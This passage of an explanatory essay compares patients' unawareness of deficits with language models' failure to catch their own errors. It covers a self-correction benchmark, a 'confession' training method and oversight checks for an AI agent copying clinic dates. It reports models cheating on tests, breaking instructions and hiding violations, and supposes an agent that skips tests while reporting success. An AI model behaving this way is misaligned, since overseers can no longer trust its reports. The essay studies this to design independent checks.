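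Goal Management Training is sometimes grouped with such aids, but it requires more of patients, who must apply the structure it provides themselves. It grew out of Duncan's work on goal neglect. Patients learn to stop what they are doing, state the main task, divide it into steps and check whether they are still on course. *Efficacy of Online Goal Management Training for Age-Associated Executive Impairment* (Zhu, D'Amico and colleagues, 2021) describes the training as increasing people's awareness of their impairments.

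Researchers have tested Goal Management Training in six randomised trials, more than any of the other 54 goal-setting tools reviewed in *Characteristics of goal-setting tools in adult rehabilitation*. The results differ between participants' own reports and objective tests. *A randomized controlled trial of Goal Management Training for executive functioning* assigned 81 people with psychosis or at risk of it to five weeks of group training or a waiting list. The trained group reported a greater improvement in executive function, and the difference lasted through six months of follow-up, but both groups improved on objective measures. *Non-pharmaceutical interventions for people living with HIV with cognitive impairment* describes a smaller study with a similar split. The training produced no significant change in test scores, and only one participant improved by more than the tests' margin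 of error, but those who attended regularly reported better thinking.

Self-reports are an awkward way to judge this treatment. Participants know whether they have had the training and may hope it worked. The training also teaches them to watch for lapses, so they could report more problems even while having fewer. A carer's rating, or a count of errands done, would avoid both difficulties.

Bertens, Fasotti and colleagues (2013), in *A randomized controlled trial on errorless learning in goal management training*, set out to test whether patients learn the steps of a task better if the therapist prevents them from making mistakes during practice. In the results, published in 2015, patients taught this way improved more on everyday tasks than those taught in the usual way. Kim and colleagues favour a seemingly opposite approach for anosognosia, in which patients try an action, fail and discuss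 why, but their training has a different aim. Failure can teach a patient that he has a deficit if he registers it as a failure. If the aim is to make a cup of tea safely, practising the wrong steps may only strengthen them.

### The same error in somebody else's words

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran a test on language models that resembles the change from a first-person to a third-person question. He took a question and a wrong answer, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In one condition the wrong answer was part of the user's message, and the model replied to it. In the other he placed the same wrong answer at the start of the model's own reply and let the model continue. A model that corrects the user but not itself evidently has the knowledge and has not used it. Tsui calls the difference the blind spot:

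blind spot = 1 − (share put right in the model's own reply ÷ share put right in the user's message)

Across 14 openly available models that do not reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. He also tested two models from Anthropic. These are the results for the stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4:

| Questions | Put right in the user's message | Put right in its own reply | Blind spot |
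|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial sums, letters and comparisons | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
| School word problems with a planted mistake | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| Harder mathematics with mistakes that models had really made | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34.4% |

The blind spot was largest on the easiest questions, so lack of ability cannot explain it. The conversational format may explain part of it. A user who writes "The answer is 3" after a sum seems to be asking for a check, and the model has to reply. After the model writes the same sentence in its own reply, the answer is complete and the most likely continuation is to stop. Tsui claims only that the speaker's role in the conversation matters, not that the model recognises its own work.

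He traces the fault to training examples. In the collections commonly used to teach ordinary models how to answer, the typical example contains no phrase such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 and 170 such phrases, respectively. He then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. On the school word problems, the share of its own errors that it corrected rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. The share it corrected in the user's message fell from about 65% to 56%, which also makes the blind spot look smaller, but most of the change came from the model correcting more of its own errors.

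An even simpler intervention was to add the word "Wait" after the error, which cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Qwen3-32B, which can run with reasoning on or off, corrected 4.5% of the errors in its own replies with reasoning off. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and switching reasoning on raised it to 89.4%. Nobody has restored a stroke patient's awareness so easily. But every answer in the benchmark was wrong, so it didn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

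Models that reason before answering had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with their own errors than with the user's. The 64.5% figure therefore applies more to an older way of using language models than to systems that reason by default.

Tsui also warns that the figure depends on errors he had planted. When he collected mistakes that three small models had made on their own and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. He treats this as a minimum for the errors that a model could have caught. Still, in about nine cases out of ten, attributing a natural mistake to someone else did not help. Whatever led the model to the mistake often also kept it from recognising it. A larger model might do better, but these results don't measure that.

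The natural mistakes are the better guide for anyone planning to have one copy of a model check another's work. Tsui suggests that this setup might avoid the blind spot, since one agent's output becomes another's input. It would help with mistakes the model already knows how to correct, but not with faults that both copies have, like those shared by the manager and the shopkeeper in Anthropic's shop.

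Feedback also has to contain evidence of the fault. The film of LM showed that she could not move her arm, but the text that Izawa and colleagues showed to quantized models contained almost no sign of their condition. The models in Barkan and colleagues' contractor game still overrated their chances after seeing plain evidence of failure. Gemini got no feedback in Cash and colleagues' sketch game and became more overconfident.

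### Rewarding an honest account separately

An AI system may also have the information and leave it out because training has rewarded answers that look good. In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI described a method to address this. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking finished a task, they asked it for a "confession", a separate report that listed the instructions it should have followed, said whether it had followed each one, and mentioned any doubts. During training, they rewarded the confession only for honesty, and its score did not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that had cheated to pass a test therefore lost no reward by admitting it. In ordinary training, admitting it in the answer itself may lower the score.

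The researchers tested the model in situations designed to provoke invented facts, broken instructions and cheating. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This means it hid or missed 22% of its violations if it broke its instructions in 20% of cases, but more than half if it did so in only 8%. Training improved the honesty of confessions only modestly, which suggests that the model could already give a fairly honest account when asked for one in this form.

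Confessing to a behavior does not correct it. An agent could admit every time that it had skipped the tests and still keep skipping them, which would look more like anosodiaphoria than anosognosia. The method also assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the reward. That is likely when the violation is obvious and a grader can check the record, but less certain when a plausible false confession would satisfy the grader just as well. Most importantly, a model can confess only what it can detect. If it has misread a document and believes its reading, it will honestly report that it complied.

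### Crosson's three levels in one agent task

Suppose a British clinic asks an AI agent to copy 3,000 appointments from an old calendar into a new one. The old calendar shows 3 April as 03/04, and the agent sometimes reads it in the American order, as 4 March.

An agent with intellectual awareness would say, when asked before starting, that it may confuse the day and the month. This warning is easy to get and is weak evidence of awareness by itself, because a model could repeat the many warnings about date formats on the internet without any information about its own habits. The clinic could compare the warning with the agent's record. If agents that never make the mistake give the same warning, it is general knowledge.

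Emergent awareness would appear in the log if, for example, the agent entered an appointment for a Sunday, noticed that the clinic is closed on Sundays, and stopped to recheck its earlier entries. To distinguish this from general caution, the clinic would compare how often the agent stops after wrong entries and after right ones.

An agent with anticipatory awareness would check which date format the old calendar uses before copying anything. It should do this more often for a calendar that writes "03/04" than for one that writes "3 April". If it checks equally often in both cases, it is following a habit, which may protect the clinic just as well but doesn't require the agent to anticipate trouble.

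Noticing problems along the way would not be enough here. The agent will read 25/04 correctly, since there is no 25th month. But 132 of the 365 dates in a year would become another valid date, because their day is no higher than 12 and differs from the month. If the agent made this mistake throughout, about 1,085 of the 3,000 appointments would be wrong. Roughly two in seven of those would land on a weekend, when the clinic is closed, which might alert the agent. The other 775 or so would look normal, and a confession written at the end would not mention them.

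### Checks that should not depend on the agent's report

Crosson's coping strategies suggest that the clinic should put its effort into protections that require no awareness, like the pager, because these are the safest. The agent may not notice or anticipate its errors, and if the clinic instructs it to check dates every time, it may drop the instruction in a long task.

| What the clinic needs to know | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
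|---|---|---|
| Did the agent copy every appointment? | Its closing message | A count of the entries in both calendars |
| Are the dates right? | Its statement that it checked them | A separate program that compares each entry with the original |
| Did it stay within its limits? | A confession, or the rule repeated in its notes | Permissions that block forbidden actions, and a log that the agent cannot edit |
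| Can it do this kind of job? | The confidence it states | Its success rate on earlier jobs of the same kind |
| Should it carry on? | Its own account of its progress | A limit on time and money that another program enforces |

The independence of the checks matters more than their number. If the same agent writes both the copy and the comparison program, it may misread 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April in both, and the comparison won't catch the error. The clinic should state the date format or have a person work out a few entries by hand.

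When no program can judge the result, a person can inspect a random sample. With 1,085 wrong entries out of 3,000, a sample of ten would include at least one error about 99% of the time. Rarer errors require larger samples. If only 1% of entries were wrong, a sample of 100 would include an error about 63% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95%. The sample has to include entries that the agent did not mark as doubtful, because its self-assessment may have failed there.

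The agent's own report is still useful when it identifies a problem, and someone should look there first. If it reports none, the clinic should do the same checks as before. A second AI system can help with these checks, preferably one built on a different model and given the original calendar instead of the first agent's summary. The clinic can test this reviewer by planting 20 wrong dates among 20 right ones and counting both the errors it catches and the right dates it flags, since a reviewer that flags all 40 would catch every error without telling wrong dates from right ones.
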